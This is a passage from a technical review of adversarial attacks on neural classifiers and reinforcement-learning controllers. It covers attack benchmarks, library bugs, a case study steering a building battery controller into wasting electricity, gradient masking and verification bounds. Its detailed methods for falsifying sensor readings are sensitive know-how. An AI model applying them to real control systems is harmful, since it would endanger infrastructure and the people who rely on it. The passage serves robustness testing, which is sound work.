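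Failing on observation 5 doesn't lower the attack's score, because the smallest known change for that observation is ε₀. The score also depends heavily on the hardest observation. If its smallest known change were 0.60 instead of 0.30, the same attack with the same errors would score 96.9. A gap of a few points can therefore mean perturbations that are 20% or even 50% larger than necessary.

### The l∞ ranking on CIFAR-10

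The table gives average scores over the five CIFAR-10 classifiers, with rounded pass counts. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its penalty weight during the run, so it doesn't need a separate search for that weight.

| Attack | Family | Score | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, original code | fixed budget | 97.5 | 1,500 |
| Iterated FGSM | fixed budget | 94.6 | 2,000 |
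| PGD | fixed budget | 93.2 | 2,000 |
| PDPGD | minimum norm | 90.8 | 1,900 |
| FMN | minimum norm | 90.4 | 2,000 |
| FGSM | fixed budget | 62.9 | 60 |
| BB, Foolbox library | minimum norm | 32.0 | 900 |

A version of Auto-PGD that targets several wrong labels in turn was slightly ahead of the ordinary one, at 97.6. FGSM needed about 60 passes instead of two because of the search over budgets. It could not have used the rest of its allowance, since it takes only one step at each budget.

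BB's score is weak evidence about the algorithm because BB ran properly on only one of the five classifiers. On that classifier, it averaged 634 backward passes and scored 90.7. On the other four, it averaged at most 23 backward passes, probably because it rarely found a starting point.

FAB's average is also unrepresentative, because its best version scored between 96.6 and 98.4 on four classifiers but only 0.6 on the fifth, whose defence distorts the gradient. This version changed the label of 99.9% of the fifth classifier's images, but with far larger perturbations than necessary.

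Auto-PGD leads even though Croce and Hein designed it for a single budget, while PDPGD and FMN search for the smallest change directly. Evidently, ten short runs of a good fixed-budget attack can find smaller perturbations than one long minimum-norm run. A tester who wants distances therefore doesn't need a minimum-norm algorithm and can get them by running Auto-PGD with a search over budgets.

The ranking doesn't show that fixed-budget attacks are better in general. Most of FMN's deficit comes from two classifiers, the one that distorts its gradient and one trained for provable robustness, where it scored about 80. On the most recent of the five, FMN scored 98.7 and the original Auto-PGD 98.4. The families also tie under l2 on CIFAR-10, where DDN and Auto-PGD both scored 92.9, and under l1 PDPGD scored 93.2 and Auto-PGD 90.9. On ImageNet under l∞, PDPGD scored 98.2 and the best ordinary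 Auto-PGD 97.

Cinà and colleagues note that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient, so its size doesn't determine how far each step goes, and that no top-ranked attack uses a fixed step size.

Scionis and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2026 by turning Auto-PGD into a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its bound within one run, as FMN does. They also replaced AttackBench's equal allowance for every attack with a greedy procedure that repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves the combined result most per added pass. Under l∞, the procedure split 4,000 passes into 3,200 for the new version of Auto-PGD and 800 for FMN. Tripling the total to 12,000 raised the average score on new classifiers only from 99.29 to 99.57.

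Neither AttackBench's 20 attacks nor the set that Scionis and colleagues drew on includes ACG. AttackBench's website lists the same 20 attacks, 102 implementations and 815 comparisons as the original paper, so it shows no sign of later additions. The evidence on ACG's efficiency therefore comes from the direct comparisons with Auto-PGD, where the two attacks took almost the same time per step.

### One attack, several libraries

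The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used attack library, has its own version of Auto-PGD. On CIFAR-10, this version scored 77.5 under l∞, 20 points below the original code. Under l1, it scored about 26, compared with 90.9 for the original.

Cinà and colleagues traced this to the default number of starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. With 100 steps per start, five starts at a single budget use at least 1,000 of the 2,000 passes, so the search ends before it reaches the smaller budgets. ART's version also made about two forward passes for every backward pass. Part of the low score therefore comes from the benchmark's rules, because extra starts could only help in a test at one fixed budget with no limit on passes.

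On ImageNet, the original code scored only 39.1 under l∞, while the version in AdvLib, a library by Rony and Ben Ayed, scored 97. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original runs used cross-entropy, while AdvLib defaults to the difference-of-logits ratio. The loss alone seems unlikely to explain the 58-point gap, because the original code scored slightly higher than AdvLib's on CIFAR-10 (97.5 against 96.2).

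The version of Auto-PGD in the TorchAttacks library apparently did not run when it received images in batches. It made one forward pass and no backward pass, so its only "successes" must be images that the classifier already got wrong. The benchmark's detailed results give it scores of 56 to 66, about the same as FGSM, but the formula gives zero to an attack that finds nothing, so these scores look like errors. When it received one image at a time, the same code performed as well as the other versions of Auto-PGD.

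For sensor data, a difference between two versions of DDN matters more. One is labelled NQ, presumably for "no quantisation", meaning it skips the rounding to 8-bit levels. On one classifier, the NQ version scored 98.0 under l2 and the standard version scored 82.4.

Implementations also differ in speed at the same number of passes. On the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the original Auto-PGD took 2.7 times as long as AdvLib's version. AdvLib is the only library in the benchmark that lets a fixed-budget attack use a different budget for each image in a batch, which is necessary for a search over budgets. This difference probably explains the gap, since Foolbox's iterated FGSM was also slow in batches but took about as long as PGD when both ran on single images.

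Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, urge practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it. For a controller, a few inexpensive checks would catch most of these faults:

- Count the forward and backward passes. A 100-step attack with no backward passes has not run.
- Try an enormous budget. If the attack still fails on some observations, something is probably wrong with it.
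- Run the code on a controller with a known answer. On the two-reading controller, the lowest margin at an l∞ budget of 0.1 is 0.17, and the smallest change is about 0.165.

### A year of hourly decisions

A battery controller that acts once an hour makes 8,760 decisions a year. Attacking all of them takes 8,760 gradient evaluations with FGSM, 175,200 with 20-step PGD, and 4.38 million with five-start ACG, which uses 500 per decision. A minimum-norm attack with 1,000 steps needs 8.76 million, as does Auto-PGD with ten budgets. The 12,000-pass combination by Scionis and colleagues would need about 53 million.

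These evaluations take little computation because the network is small. Broda-Milian's single-building controller has about 73,000 weights before its output layer, so one gradient evaluation takes roughly 150,000 multiplications, and 4.38 million evaluations take about 660 billion. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, needs about four billion for one forward pass, so the whole year's audit takes about as much arithmetic as classifying 160 images.

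In practice, the overhead of each call to the network matters more than the arithmetic, so the running time depends on how many observations the tester can process together. With a recorded year of observations, the tester can put all five starts for each of the 8,760 hours into one batch of 43,800, and ACG finishes after 100 evaluations of that batch.

If an attack affects what happens next, the simulation has to run the hours in order. A false reading at noon changes how much the battery charges, and therefore the true charge level at one o'clock. If each evaluation takes a millisecond, running 4.38 million in sequence takes 73 minutes. Running each hour's five starts in parallel could reduce this to about 15 minutes. The tester can also simulate several years or buildings at the same time.

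These attacks take so little compute that a weak one is hard to justify for an offline audit. It makes more sense to run two or three different attacks and keep the best perturbation for each observation.

### Attacks inside a control cycle

An attacker on a live system has to finish before the controller acts. This hardly restricts an attack on the battery controller, which acts once an hour, because 3.6 million one-millisecond evaluations fit into that time. A robot that acts 50 times a second leaves the attacker 20 milliseconds, enough for at most 20 evaluations, and fewer because reading the sensors and delivering the false values also take time.

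Twenty steps may still be enough to find most of the failures that PGD can find. On the 12 defended classifiers that Doldo and colleagues tested, successful runs took an average of three to eight steps, although a few images needed far more. An attacker can also start each search from the previous time step's perturbation, which may still work if the readings have changed little.

Other attacks do most of their computation in advance. After long training, the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues needs only one forward pass through its own network at each time step. Strong attacks are therefore still possible when the control cycle is too short for a long gradient search. If a controller withstands a search limited to 20 steps, the result applies to an attacker with similar hardware and no time to prepare. A full offline search better indicates what a faster or better-prepared attacker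 could do.

### Attacks inside training

Training a controller to resist attack requires substantial computation because the attack runs again at every update. An ordinary update takes one gradient evaluation per observation. Adding k-step PGD raises this to k + 1, so ten steps require 11 times as many gradient evaluations, while FGSM only doubles the number.

Suppose a battery controller trains on 50 simulated years, with one update per simulated hour on a batch of 256 stored observations. Ordinary training takes about 112 million gradient evaluations. Ten-step PGD adds 1.12 billion, which is 256 times as many as the yearly ACG audit uses.

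Testing an image classifier can take as much computation as training it. Doldo and colleagues estimate that evaluating ImageNet's test set once with 1,000 PGD steps is equivalent to 100 passes through the training data. In the battery example, by contrast, the ACG audit takes only 4% as many evaluations as ordinary training. A developer who has only enough computing power to use FGSM during training can therefore still run a much stronger attack in the final test, which would show whether the controller has learned to resist only single-step attacks.

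## A worked comparison on a building battery controller

Most of the evidence on ACG and BB comes from image classifiers. Broda-Milian ran both attacks on a building's battery controller and, with colleagues, published a shorter account of the same experiments. The first attacks changed nearly all of the controller's actions, but the building drew only about 5% more electricity from the grid. Later attacks did far more damage. Some attacks failed because of problems with the attack software, not because the controller was robust.

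### The controller and its performance without an attack

The controller runs one house's battery in CityLearn, using data recorded in California homes. It acts once an hour for a simulated year. Six of its 31 normalised inputs give the time and date. Another 16 are temperature, humidity and two measures of sunlight, each with forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. The rest are the electricity price with its three forecasts, the carbon intensity of grid electricity, the household load, solar generation, net consumption and the battery's charge.

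Broda-Milian trained the controller with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward was the negative of the energy drawn from the grid. Controllers with fewer than ten actions did much worse and performance peaked at around 20, so the final controller has 20 levels of charging and discharging. The actions had to be discrete because the library's version of ACG only attacks classifiers.

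CityLearn divides each metric by its value for the same building without a battery. The controller scored 0.88 for electricity drawn from the grid, a saving of 12%, and 0.89 for the average daily peak. It scored 1.09 for ramping, the total hour-to-hour change in grid demand, so it made ramping worse even without an attack.

### Two untargeted attacks

The first test used ACG to look for perturbations within an l∞ budget of 0.07 that changed the controller's action in any way, with 500 steps per observation. With five starts of 100 steps, it succeeded on 97% of observations. Splitting the same 500 steps into 40 starts of about 12 steps raised this to 98.7%, and also increasing the first step to 2ε, the size Yamamura and colleagues use, raised it to 99.3%. Broda-Milian gives the library's default first step as ε/2 in one place and ε/3 in another. Over a year of hourly decisions, the two changes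 together would cut the number of failed attacks from about 263 to 61.

ACG also failed at different hours from run to run, while its success rate stayed about the same. Many of the failures therefore came from unlucky random starts, and another run would have changed the controller's action.

Broda-Milian gave ACG a list of budgets, searched the list by bisection, and found that a budget below 0.07 was enough on 97.7% of observations. Running all the budgets in parallel was slower than bisection because the program had to wait for the unsuccessful searches at the smallest budgets to use up all their steps.

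With its default settings, BB, the minimum-norm attack, changed the action at every hour. The average l∞ size of its perturbations was 0.027, equivalent to 0.7 °C in outdoor temperature or 2.7 percentage points of battery charge. The largest was 0.41, or 41 points of charge. On one day that Broda-Milian plotted, BB's perturbations were well above 0.07 at two hours when ACG also changed the action, so BB's perturbation is sometimes much larger than the smallest one that would work.

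### An impossible spread

ACG's perturbations had an average size of 0.052, nearly twice BB's, but there is something wrong with this measurement. The reported standard deviation is 0.082. If every perturbation were between 0 and 0.07, the standard deviation could be at most 0.035, and only if half of the perturbations were 0 and the other half 0.07. With an average of 0.052, the limit is lower still:

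√(0.052 × (0.07 − 0.052)) ≈ 0.031.

At least one perturbation must have been 0.18 or larger to produce a standard deviation of 0.082 with that average. Broda-Milian noticed that the figure was too large for the budget but did not find the cause. The library also returned readings that were not between 0 and 1 and apparently altered inputs that Broda-Milian had masked, so a software fault is likely.

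The comparison with BB depends on how large the stray perturbations were. If they were of size 1, they would make up about 0.7% of all perturbations and the rest would average 0.045, still well above BB. If they were of size 0.3, they would make up about 10% and the rest would average 0.025, slightly below BB. The data therefore don't show which attack found smaller changes. ACG's 99% success rate may also include perturbations that exceeded the budget.

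Broda-Milian also used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy to test whether the altered observations, as a group, differed from the true ones. The test did not distinguish ACG's observations from the true ones, but it did distinguish BB's unless the battery's charge was excluded. This suggests that BB made its largest changes to that reading. An attack with a small average perturbation is therefore not necessarily hard to notice.

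### Why near-total success did so little damage

The table shows each cost relative to the same building without a battery:

| Attack | Electricity from the grid | Average daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Untargeted ACG | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Untargeted BB | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |

Electricity use rose by 3% under ACG and 6% under BB. Broda-Milian summarises the regret, which is the performance lost to an attack over a whole run, as around 5%. Although that is small next to the 99% success rate, ACG wiped out a quarter of the controller's 12% saving and BB about 40%. The other two measures rose more. BB increased ramping by 22% and the daily peak by 13%, which made the peak slightly worse than with no battery.

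The attacks did limited damage because they usually replaced an action with a similar one. The new action was on average two or three levels away from the original. ACG switched the battery between charging and discharging at only 6.36% of time steps, and BB at 7.51%. An untargeted attack produces whichever different action is easiest to reach, and on this controller that was normally charging or discharging slightly more or slightly less.

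Many of these errors also cancel out. If the battery charges 10% too much at noon and 10% too little at one o'clock, it ends up with the right charge. In Broda-Milian's plots, the attacked actions often oscillate around the original ones in this way.

The simulator also limits the harm a bad control decision can do. According to *CityLearn* (2020), which describes an earlier version, the simulator overrides the controller whenever necessary to meet the building's heating and cooling demand. The simulated grid can supply any amount of power, so a badly timed charge raises the bill but never causes a blackout.

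Broda-Milian looked for critical hours by attacking only when the controller's estimate of future reward was above its median. This did less damage than attacking a random half of the hours, and Broda-Milian concluded that CityLearn has no critical hours. I don't think the test can show that, because the estimate can be high even when the choice of action makes little difference. A better test would attack the hours with the largest difference in estimated value between the best and worst actions.

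### Targeted attacks: ACG fails where BB succeeds

To do more damage, Broda-Milian trained a second PPO controller with the reward reversed, so that it learned to waste as much electricity as possible. Each hour, this adversary chose an action and the attack tried to make the original controller take it. The adversary mostly alternated between heavy charging and heavy discharging.

ACG reached the target only about 25% of the time, even with a budget of 0.7, which lets every reading move by most of its range. It also did less damage than the untargeted version. A tester who ran only ACG might have concluded that nobody could steer this controller.

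BB reached the target every time. Electricity use rose to 3.27 times that of a building without a battery, the daily peak to 2.93 times and ramping to 17.46 times. Electricity use was 3.7 times higher than with the undisturbed controller.

BB's perturbations also show that ACG failed because its search missed successful perturbations within its budget. BB's perturbations had an average size of 0.29, a standard deviation of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.8. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean, at most 4.6% of them were 0.7 or larger. At least 95% of the hours in BB's run therefore had a successful perturbation within ACG's budget, but ACG found one only a quarter of the time.

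The two attacks didn't face exactly the same observations, because each had already pushed the battery to a different charge. But the weather, prices and time of day were the same in both runs, and the remaining differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 70 percentage points. Broda-Milian saved the observations and targets from a BB run for another experiment, and running ACG on that set would have shown whether the different observations contributed to the gap.

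ACG's loss may be part of the problem, because it can raise the target action's score above the original action's while a third action still scores highest. The 20 actions are ordered levels, so a perturbation that favours "discharge 100%" probably also favours "discharge 90%", and the attack fails if the 90% action scores highest. BB avoids this difficulty because it starts from an observation that already produces the target action.

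BB's perturbations were too large to hide. A change of 0.29 is equivalent to 7.7 °C or 29 percentage points of battery charge, hour after hour. Broda-Milian tried to shrink them in three ways:

- Other settings for BB did no better than the defaults.
- A controller with only 50 training episodes needed changes about two thirds as large as one with 500.
- Taking the targets from a well-trained controller, whose choices were closer to the original ones, also reduced the size, though not by enough.

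Broda-Milian inferred from the first result that the large perturbations didn't come from an inefficient search. But all of these trials used BB, and a different algorithm might find smaller ones, so 0.29 is an upper bound on the average distance.

### Seconds per decision

ACG took less than 3 seconds per decision and targeted BB took 4 to 16 seconds. Over a simulated year, that is at most 7.3 hours with ACG and 10 to 39 hours with BB. Broda-Milian puts a full run of targeted BB at about 24 hours.

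BB spent most of this time trying random observations until one produced the target action. The library generated and tested these observations one at a time. Generating and testing them in batches of 10,000 made the search up to four times faster.

Broda-Milian also tried to skip the guessing by starting BB from recorded observations with the right action, but the success rate fell. BB should always succeed from a valid starting point, so this may be another fault in the library. A tester who supplies starting observations should check that the success rate stays at 100%.

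### Aiming at a group of actions

Broda-Milian used the grouped loss, which aims to reverse charging and discharging, because the untargeted attacks were weak and the targeted ones were conspicuous. Broda-Milian had first used ACG to target single actions on the opposite side, one after another, but this never worked at budgets up to 0.1.

The library couldn't attack continuous controllers directly, so Broda-Milian wrote a simple PGD attack with 100 steps and a step size that halves at fixed intervals. The continuous controller in this comparison came from soft actor-critic (SAC), a training method that works only with continuous actions. Both controllers faced an l∞ budget of 0.05:

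| Controller | Loss | Electricity from the grid | Average daily peak | Ramping | Charging and discharging reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete (PPO) | ordinary | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| Discrete (PPO) | grouped | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |
| Continuous (SAC) | ordinary | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
| Continuous (SAC) | grouped | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |

On the discrete controller, the grouped loss reversed six times as many decisions as the ordinary loss with the same algorithm, budget and number of steps. It also did more damage than untargeted ACG did with a larger budget. In every hour with a reversed decision, a budget of 0.05 was enough to reach at least one opposite action, so ACG's complete failure to reach a single opposite action at 0.1 was probably another failure of search.

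ACG did worse than this simple PGD with the grouped loss as well, although it had ten times as many steps. On the continuous controller, it reversed nearly as many decisions (92.0%) but changed the action by only 0.57 on average, on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.96 for PGD. This is probably because the library stops ACG as soon as it succeeds, when the action has only just changed sign and the battery is almost idle, while PGD continues until its steps run out.

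Early stopping can't explain the result on the discrete controller, where ACG reversed 21.2% of decisions and PGD 26.1%. Broda-Milian suggests that the grouped loss may be flawed, because a better optimiser did less damage with it. But a flawed loss would not explain why ACG reversed fewer decisions, since the loss is designed to produce reversals. A fault in the library's code seems a more likely cause, especially as its version of Auto-PGD also did badly in AttackBench. Comparing the final losses of the two attacks would show whether ACG had really maximised the loss.

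### Are discrete controllers more robust?

In the PGD comparison, the discrete controller lost much less performance than the continuous one. The two also differed in their training method, so Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a continuous controller with PPO to separate the two factors. They attacked all three controllers with a version of grouped PGD that was meant to escape notice. It had a budget of 0.03, with a much smaller limit for net consumption, and left the time and solar generation unchanged. The table shows how much each cost rose:

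| Controller | Electricity from the grid | Average daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete PPO | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| Continuous PPO | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| Continuous SAC | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

For electricity use, the discrete PPO controller lost about a quarter as much as the continuous one. This is expected because small changes in the scores rarely change a discrete action. The paper recommends discrete actions as the default for controllers of physical systems.

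The evidence for that advice is weaker than it seems. The advantage almost disappears for ramping, where SAC did best. The continuous PPO controller also needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward to perform as well as the others, so the action space wasn't the only difference. The comparison also included only one controller of each kind.

### Training the controller against an adversary

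Broda-Milian then retrained the discrete controller by the method of Zhang and colleagues, which alternates between training the controller and training an adversary that alters its readings. The limits on the adversary were hard to set. Broda-Milian first let it move the charge reading by up to 0.47 and the price by up to 0.90, and the controller learned never to use the battery. Limits of 0.32 and 0.52 worked, while limits half that size had almost no effect on the controller. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a recurring problem in the field, since attacks that are too strong destroy the learning signal and weaker ones may produce no real robustness.

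The retrained controller was almost immune to a new learned adversary that it had not met in training. Against the gradient attacks, its success rates hardly improved:

| Attack | Success on the original controller | Success on the retrained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted ACG with budget search | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Grouped PGD, budget 0.03 | 39.0% | 44.7% |
| Targeted BB | 100% | 93.4% |

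Yet every attack caused less regret than before. The retrained controller still changed its action when attacked, but the new actions did less harm.

In exchange, it performed worse in normal operation. Under the same untargeted attack, it still used more electricity than the original controller, although its costs, peaks and ramping were lower. Broda-Milian doesn't recommend the method for a house like this one but thinks it could be worthwhile for a large storage plant.

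So whether the retrained controller is better depends on the measure. It is no better by success rate, better by regret, and worse by total electricity use under untargeted attack. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for another kind of learned controller, makes the general point that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how it is evaluated.

An analysis of input importance showed that the retrained controller relied more on the time of day, which the adversary couldn't alter during training, and less on the battery's charge and the household load. This shift may explain some of the robustness. An attack that falsified the clock might therefore undo part of the benefit, but Broda-Milian's tests don't cover that case.

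### One building and one library

The untargeted ACG results are averages over five runs that used the same controller, building and year of data and differed mainly in ACG's random starts. They are therefore weak evidence of how another controller would fare, even one trained in the same way on a neighbouring building.

The ACG and BB implementations both came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox's faults affect ACG's results most, so the experiments are poor evidence that ACG is a weak algorithm. The damage figures are more reliable because CityLearn computed them from the controller's actions, but they apply only to the readings the toolbox supplied, including any that exceeded the budget.

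The finding that wrong actions did little harm may be the least likely to carry over to other systems. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), the controllers operate a simulated power network in which lines can overload. In one example, an attack left a line overloaded at the first time step. The network became unstable at the sixth, and a blackout followed soon after. An adversarially trained version of the same controller spread the load better from the start and kept the network running.

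## Checking the result: failed searches, proven bounds and whole trajectories

ACG's targeted search failed on Broda-Milian's battery controller, and only BB's success showed that the search was at fault. Often, though, a tester can find signs of a faulty search without running a second attack. When there are no such signs, the tester can sometimes prove whether a harmful perturbation exists.

### Signs of a failed search

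| Sign | What to try |
|---|---|
| Success stays below 100% with no limit on the budget | Change the loss, or start from a logged observation with a different action |
| A one-step attack reaches a higher loss than an iterated one | Change the step size and add restarts |
| Success falls, or the lowest margin rises, as the budget grows | Start each run from the best perturbation found at the smaller budget |
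| The loss is still rising at the last step | Add steps or make them larger |
| Random points or a black-box attack succeed where the gradient attack failed | Check for gradient masking (explained below) |

The check for a rising loss comes from *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021). The other signs come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

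FGSM fails the unlimited-budget check on the two-reading controller. It always raises both readings by the same amount, which never changes the action, so its success rate is 0% at every budget. However, raising only the first reading by 0.4 changes the action.

If the tester holds the clock or the price fixed, there may be no permitted observation that leads to another action. To find out, the tester can take logged hours in which the controller chose a different action and set the fixed inputs to their current values. If the controller still chooses a different action for any of those hours, the attack should be able to succeed.

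One-step and iterated attacks should be compared on the loss they both maximise. In Chung and Zhang's voltage experiment, PGD reached a higher loss than FGSM, so PGD's search had worked even though FGSM reduced the reward more.

The margin can show that a search has failed before the success rate does. On the two-reading controller, PGD with a step size of 0.4 lowers the margin to 0.125 at a budget of 0.12, but only to 0.24 at a budget of 0.13, where it starts to cycle. The lowest achievable margin can't rise when the budget grows, so the second search must have missed it. The success rate doesn't show this failure because neither run changed the action.

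Pintor and colleagues check whether the loss was still rising when an attack ended by measuring the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. They treat a share of 1% or more as a sign that the attack stopped too early. When PGD took ten steps of 0.02 on the two-reading controller, the last step accounted for 19% of the fall in the margin. The accuracy of one published defence dropped from 48% under ten steps of PGD to 0% under 100 steps.

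Random sampling takes little compute on a small network. On the two-reading controller, about 1.8% of the points within an l∞ budget of 0.2 change the action, so 300 random points have a better than 99% chance of finding an attack where FGSM found none. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 points or more, which for Broda-Milian's network takes about as much arithmetic as classifying two images with ResNet-50. Even if none of those points changes the action, that is weak evidence of robustness.

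### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradient when harmful perturbations exist but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because of a step such as rounding.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one pass to the next because the network or its input contains random noise.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use, typically in very deep or repeated computations.

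Suppose a controller rounds the temperature to a whole degree before passing it to the network. A slight change in the temperature almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't change that reading. Athalye and colleagues solve this by keeping the rounding in the forward pass but ignoring it in the backward pass, as if the temperature had gone straight into the network. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Using the approximation in both passes was much less effective against one defence they tested and useless against another.

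An attack on a randomised controller should average the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues handle vanishing gradients by rewriting the problem in different variables. If the gradient vanishes only because the scores are very large, rescaling them or using the margin loss is enough.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, one of which kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

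A tester can look for gradient masking before running an attack. Pintor and colleagues take ten inputs and check that each has a nonzero gradient. They also compute the loss at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 of each input. If the loss at these points differs from the loss at the input by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably too noisy to follow.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a classifier that passes the checks. Its accuracy was 76.8% after one step of PGD and 44.8% after 40 steps. As the budget rose from 8/255 to 64/255, accuracy fell steadily to 8.1%, and it reached zero at a very large budget. Perturbations computed on another network were weaker than those computed on the classifier itself. Sampling 100,000 random points around each image that had survived PGD found no failures.

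The checks can also disagree. On Habibi and colleagues' randomised classifier, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.1% as PGD went from ten steps to 100, and a black-box attack was less effective than the gradient attacks. Both results are reassuring, but perturbations computed on another network lowered accuracy more than any attack on the classifier itself. This result outweighs the other two because it proves that the gradient attacks missed some failures.

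A warning sign doesn't show how large the error is. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no budget limit on ten images for each of six published classifiers, and it failed on at least two of the ten for every classifier. They call all six evaluations unreliable. But for one of the six, Croce and Hein had measured 59.5% accuracy with Auto-PGD and 60.1% with FAB at a budget of 8/255. FAB searches quite differently, so their close agreement suggests that Auto-PGD had not missed much at that budget.

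### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Different attacks tend to fail on different networks, which is the main argument for running several. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD aimed at each of nine other labels in turn, with a targeted version of the difference-of-logits ratio
- FAB, also aimed at nine labels
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries.

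The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as a failure of the classifier if any of the four attacks changes its label.

Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers without random components and found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. On one classifier, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% accuracy, while the targeted version reduced it to zero. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples and accuracy stayed at 79.3%, but Square Attack cut it to 20.4%.

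Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Pintor and colleagues' results on a classifier that rejects suspicious inputs support this caution. Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio loss reduced its accuracy only to 68%, while PGD with properly chosen settings reduced it to 1%.

Researchers still treated AutoAttack as a standard in 2025 and 2026, though many adapted or criticised it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls it an important benchmark but bases its main results on FGSM and PGD. It also repeats earlier complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB as too weak and shortens the other attacks to save computation, which raises measured accuracy by about 0.5%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training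 data privacy* uses the full set of attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving".

Scionis and colleagues, who make the most detailed criticism, criticize AutoAttack for testing only one budget, not showing how close its result is to the worst case, and not letting the tester trade accuracy against computation. Judged over the whole robustness curve, their combination of minimum-norm attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 new classifiers under l1, 12 under l2 and 10 under l∞.

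AutoAttack needs changes before it can test most controllers. Its targeted difference-of-logits ratio loss requires at least four actions, and using it with nine targets requires ten actions. Its Square Attack changes square patches of an image, but a list of sensor readings has no such patches. For a controller with three actions, a tester can still build an ensemble from Auto-PGD on the margin loss, a minimum-norm attack and plain random search.

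### What a proof adds

Attacks give only an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the action, but a verifier can give a lower bound. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a description of a failure, such as "the margin is below zero". An exact verifier either returns a permitted input that causes the failure or proves that none exists.

A simple kind of proof uses interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of values that each term can take. The margin of the two-reading controller is

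m = 0.3 − a − 0.5b + 8ab.

Under an l∞ budget of ε, the three terms that vary can't fall below −ε, −0.5ε and −8ε². So the margin is at least

0.3 − 1.5ε − 8ε²,

which is positive for every budget up to 0.121. This proves that no perturbation smaller than that can change the action.

The true limit is about 0.165. The proven limit is lower because the proof allows every term to take its worst value at once. The first two terms are worst when a and b are both positive, but 8ab is worst when they have opposite signs. Splitting the permitted region into four parts by the signs of a and b removes some of these impossible combinations and raises the proven limit to 0.141.

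The best perturbation in the FMN example had a size of 0.168. Together, the two results give:

| Budget | What the tester knows |
|---|---|
| up to 0.141 | no perturbation changes the action |
| between 0.141 and 0.168 | undecided |
| 0.168 or more | at least one perturbation changes the action |

The gap alone doesn't show whether the proof is loose or the attack is weak. Splitting the region further would raise the lower bound, and a better attack would reduce the upper bound, until they met near 0.165. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so its running time can grow very quickly with network size. Many verifiers therefore compute looser bounds that take less time.

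The same comparison can be made at a single budget. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% under an l∞ budget of 0.3. The original attack left accuracy at 96.38%, which is 3.06 percentage points above the proven bound. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, which is 0.64 points above the bound, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. Most of the original gap therefore came from a weak attack.

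### FGSM and PGD against a verifier

In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) compared attacks with a verifier on control networks for three tasks: Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Mountain Car (driving a car out of a valley) and Aurora (controlling Internet congestion). They wanted to know how far two networks trained for the same task could disagree on the same input. Like an attack that changes a single controller's action, this is a search for the worst input in a permitted region.

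The verifier found the largest disagreement for each of 120 pairs of networks per experiment. Amir and colleagues then repeated the search with FGSM, PGD, or a version of PGD that also handles conditions on the networks' outputs:

| Networks | Attack | Matched the verifier | Found a smaller disagreement | No valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, short training | FGSM | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Aurora, short training | PGD | 104 | 16 | 0 |
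| Aurora, long training | FGSM | 111 | 9 | 0 |
| Cartpole | constrained PGD | 56 | 61 | 3 |
| Mountain Car | constrained PGD | 38 | 35 | 47 |

PGD matched the verifier on 87% of the Aurora pairs it attacked. The constrained version matched it on 47% of the Cartpole pairs and 32% of the Mountain Car pairs.

These errors affected which controllers survived the selection. Amir and colleagues discard networks that disagree strongly with the others, since these are likely to behave badly on unfamiliar inputs. Only good controllers remained when they used the verifier's scores, but when they used the attacks' scores, bad Cartpole and Mountain Car controllers remained under all three selection rules they tried.

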